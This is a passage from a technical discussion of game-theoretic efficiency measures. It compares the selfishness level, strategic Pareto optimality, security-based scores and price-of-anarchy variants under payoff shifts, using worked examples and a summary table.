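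In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who leaves (C,C) gains 1 and lowers social welfare from 4 to 3. Adding α times social welfare to each player's payoff offsets this gain if α is at least 1, so the selfishness level is 1. Apt and Schäfer divide the gain from each profitable deviation by the resulting loss in social welfare. The largest of these ratios is the smallest α that makes a given optimum an equilibrium, and the selfishness level is the lowest such α across all optima. If a player can gain by moving from one optimum to another, no α can make the first an equilibrium, because the move doesn't lower social welfare. In matching pennies, every outcome is an optimum and some player can always gain by moving to another, so the selfishness level is infinite.

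Players can create the same incentives as adding a share of welfare to everyone's payoff, without outside money, by redividing what they already have. In the dilemma, each player would receive one third of their own payoff plus one third of the total. Both then get 2 at (C,C) and 1 at (D,D), while at the unequal profiles the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 1. A player therefore no longer gains by leaving (C,C).

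Apt and Schäfer prove that adding a common constant to all payoffs or multiplying them by a common factor does not change the selfishness level. Adding a different constant for each player does not change it either, because the calculation uses only differences in payoffs and welfare. In the earlier public goods game, where an authority multiplies n players' contributions by c, a player who withholds one unit gains 1 − c/n and lowers welfare by c − 1. The selfishness level is therefore (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). With c = 2, it is 0.5 for four players and 0.98 for a hundred, while the price of anarchy is 2 in both cases. The show-up fee that lowered the price of anarchy to 1.5 does not change the selfishness level.

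Multiplying players' payoffs by different factors can change the selfishness level. If we triple player 1's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the social optimum moves to (D,C). Player 2 gains 1 by switching to D, which lowers welfare from 9 to 4, so the selfishness level falls from 1 to 1/5.

Opponent-dependent shifts can also change the selfishness level, sometimes in the opposite direction to the price of anarchy. Suppose we add x > −1 to a player's payoff when the opponent cooperates. A player who leaves (C,C) still gains 1 but now lowers welfare by 1 + x. The selfishness level is therefore 1/(1 + x), while the price of anarchy is 2 + x.

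| Added if the opponent cooperates | Welfare gap | Price of anarchy | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 18 | 10 | 1/9 |

When cooperation is very valuable to the other player, defection greatly reduces total welfare, but even a slight concern for total welfare prevents it. When cooperation produces almost no net benefit, defection reduces total welfare only a little, but players would cooperate only if their concern for it were extreme. At x = −1, every profile has the same welfare, so mutual defection becomes an optimum and the selfishness level drops to 0.

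Apt and Schäfer show that any positive selfishness level can occur together with any price of stability above 1. They also find that Cournot competition, in which firms choose their output, has an infinite selfishness level. In the earlier market, each of two firms earns its own output multiplied by the difference between 12 and total output. Total profit is 32 in equilibrium and 36 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is only 1.125. But if each firm produces 3, which is optimal, and one of them then adds a small amount h, that firm gains 3h − h² while total profit falls by only h². The ratio of its gain to the fall in total profit is 3/h − 1, which grows without limit as h shrinks, so no finite α can stop the firm from expanding. The same is true of other ways of dividing the optimal output.

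### Strategic Pareto optimality

A reference that varies with the opponents' actions can cancel any payoff shift. The test of strategic Pareto optimality from *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (October 2025) works this way. If x* is the equilibrium, player i's result at another profile x is

u_i(x) − u_i(x*_i, x_-i).

The equilibrium passes the test if no profile gives every player a positive result. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive factor doesn't change the sign of the result, so none of the four kinds of change affects the test's outcome.

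The paper's main theorem connects the test to learning. It states that any locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium is locally strategically Pareto optimal, meaning that no nearby profile gives every player a positive result. Uniform stability concerns how play moves near the equilibrium when each player keeps adjusting towards a higher payoff. It requires a linear approximation of this movement to have only purely imaginary eigenvalues, which correspond to circling without drifting in or out. This must hold however the players weigh different directions of improvement. Local uniform stability requires the same at every profile in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

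The connection is easiest to see with two players who have two strategies each. Let p and q be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of choosing their first strategies differ from the mixed equilibrium. Player 1's gain from raising p is proportional to q, and player 2's gain from raising q is proportional to p, so their results can be written as

apq for player 1 and bpq for player 2,

where the game determines a and b. If a and b have the same sign, some choice of p and q makes both results positive. The eigenvalues are then real, and one is positive, so play moves away from the equilibrium. If a and b have opposite signs, one player's result is positive only when the other's is negative. The eigenvalues are imaginary, and play circles. In the stag hunt, a and b are both 4, so the mixed equilibrium is unstable and fails the test. In matching pennies they are 4 and −4, so the mixed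 equilibrium is stable in this sense and passes.

The theorem does not apply to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which is a pure equilibrium, but we can apply the definition directly. A player who cooperates with probability q gets exactly q less than by always defecting, whatever the opponent does. Since this difference from always defecting is never positive for either player, (D,D) is strategically Pareto optimal. The paper describes its test as excluding behaviour of the kind seen in the prisoner's dilemma, yet mutual defection passes because the test removes the part of the payoffs that makes it inefficient. For the same reason, every equilibrium in which all players play dominant strategies passes, however bad it is for them.

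An equilibrium can also fail the test and still be the best outcome for everyone. The paper gives an example with these payoffs:

| | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 1** | 4, 4 | −1, −10 | −3, 6 |
| **Player 1: 2** | −10, −1 | 2, 2 | 8, −1 |
| **Player 1: 3** | 6, −3 | −1, 8 | −5, −5 |

The only pure equilibrium is (2,2). At (1,1), each player gets 4, but would get −10 by switching alone to strategy 2. The difference is 14 for both players, so the equilibrium fails the test. If we subtract 6, 2 or 8 from a player's payoff when the opponent plays strategy 1, 2 or 3 respectively, each player gets 0 at (2,2), and neither can get more at any other profile. The equilibrium still fails, because the shift lowers both payoffs in each comparison by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged.

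### Comparing outcomes with safe play

Piliouras and colleagues propose two measures based on caution. For payoffs, the first compares a player's payoff at a profile with their security level, as described earlier. The second is the player's payoff minus what their safe strategy, which guarantees the security level, would have earned against the opponents' actual choices. If several strategies are equally safe, the definition uses the most random one.

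These measures can detect poor outcomes that satisfy a bound on the price of anarchy. Suppose ten players each choose one of two machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine. If they all choose the same machine, each has a cost of 10, for a total of 100. The lowest possible total is 50, so the ratio is 2, within the bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games. But a player who picks a machine at random has an expected cost of 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, whatever the others do, so everyone's cost is 4.5 higher than the expected cost they could have guaranteed. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this shortfall grows without limit as players are added.

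However, crowding onto one machine is not an equilibrium. In any Nash equilibrium, a player gets at least their security level and cannot gain by switching to their safe strategy, so both measures are nonnegative. They help to rule out outcomes that no cautious player should accept, but we cannot tell from their signs whether an equilibrium is inefficient.

Adding a constant to a player's payoffs changes neither measure, and multiplying the payoffs by a positive factor multiplies the player's score by that factor, so its sign stays the same. A shift that depends on the opponent's action can change the first measure, even at the equilibrium. At (D,D) in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 and can guarantee 1, so the score is 0. If we add 3 to a player's payoff when the opponent defects, each player gets 4 at (D,D) but can guarantee only 3, so the score rises to 1.

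The second measure compares two strategies against the same opponents, so a shift cancels as long as the safe strategy stays the same. In the dilemma it always does, because defection is dominant. Each player's score is 0 at (D,D) and −1 at (C,C) in every shifted version, including the original, where both players prefer (C,C). In the stag hunt, a shift can change which strategy is safe:

| | Original game | Add 5 if the other hunts hare |
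|---|---|---|
| Safe strategy | Hare | Stag |
| Each player's score at (S,S) | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Each player's score at (H,H) | 3 − 3 = 0 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

The shift reverses the order of the two equilibria.

### The limit on fully invariant measures

A measure of efficiency should distinguish an equilibrium that is Pareto dominated from one that gives every player their highest possible payoff. No measure can do this if it assigns each equilibrium a value that depends only on the game and never changes after a payoff shift.

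The proof needs only the prisoner's dilemma and the version that subtracts 2 from a player's payoff when the opponent cooperates.

- In the original game, (C,C) gives both players 2 and (D,D) gives both 1, so (D,D) is Pareto dominated.
- In the second game, (D,D) gives both players 1, and no profile gives either player more.
- The two games differ by a payoff shift, so the measure has the same value at (D,D) in both.

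The same problem arises at every pure equilibrium of any finite game in which at least two players have a choice of strategies. As the earlier constructions showed, one shift gives every player their highest payoff at the equilibrium, and another makes the equilibrium Pareto dominated. A fully invariant measure has the same value after both shifts.

Incentives alone can make a mixed equilibrium inefficient. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium is Pareto dominated after every shift, and its welfare is at least 1.5 below the maximum. We can define a fully invariant measure as the smallest gap, over all shifts, between an equilibrium's welfare and the maximum. This measure is 1.5 for the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium and 0 for every pure equilibrium, since some shift makes that pure equilibrium optimal.

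Shifting the payoffs also never changes a price of anarchy computed for a separately fixed objective, such as the regulator's tonnes of pollution avoided. This is consistent with the proof, because this ratio measures how well equilibria meet the regulator's goal and does not show which outcome the players prefer.

### Which measure to use

The choice of measure depends on what is uncertain about the payoffs. If only the zero points are arbitrary, the welfare gap measures how much the players lose, and the selfishness level measures how much concern for total welfare would make an optimum stable. If the players' units are not comparable either, Pareto comparisons and the Nash ratio remain valid, but the size of the ratio depends on the reference outcome. If we do not know how much players value what the others do, none of these measures can supply that information, so it is better to calculate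 the welfare gap across the range of plausible values than to report a single invariant number.

The table lists the measures discussed so far. "Scales" means that the value is multiplied by the factor, or by each player's own factor when the factors are individual. The last two columns show each measure's value at (D,D) in the original dilemma and in the version that subtracts 2 when the opponent cooperates. The Invariant Price of Anarchy uses a reference payoff of −1 for each player, and its entries for constants and factors assume that the reference changes with the payoffs. The Nash version uses equal weights.

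| Measure | Separate constants | Common factor | Individual factors | Opponent-dependent shift | (D,D), original | (D,D), subtract 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Same | Same | Same | May change | Dominated | Optimal |
| Whether total welfare is highest | Same | Same | May change | May change | No | Yes |
| Whether the worst-off player does best | May change | Same | May change | May change | No | Yes |
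| Welfare gap | Same | Scales | May change | May change | 2 | 0 |
| Price of anarchy | May change | Same | May change | May change | 2 | 1 |
| Price of stability | May change | Same | May change | May change | 2 | 1 |
| Average price over equilibria | May change | Same | May change | May change | 2 | 1 |
| Price of anarchy for a separate objective, fixed at the original totals | Same | Same | Same | Same | 2 | 2 |
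| Invariant Price of Anarchy, sum | Same | Same | May change | May change | 1.5 | 1 |
| Invariant Price of Anarchy, Nash | Same | Same | Same | May change | 1.5 | 1 |
| Invariant Price of Anarchy, worst-off | Same | Same | May change | May change | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfishness level | Same | Same | May change | May change | 1 | 0 |
| Pareto comparison with cautious play | Same | Same | Same | May change | Equal | Equal |
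| Payoff minus security level | Same | Scales | Scales | May change | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff minus that of the safe strategy | Same | Scales | Scales | May change | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic Pareto optimality | Same | Same | Same | Same | Optimal | Optimal |
| Smallest welfare gap under any shift | Same | Scales | May change | Same | 0 | 0 |
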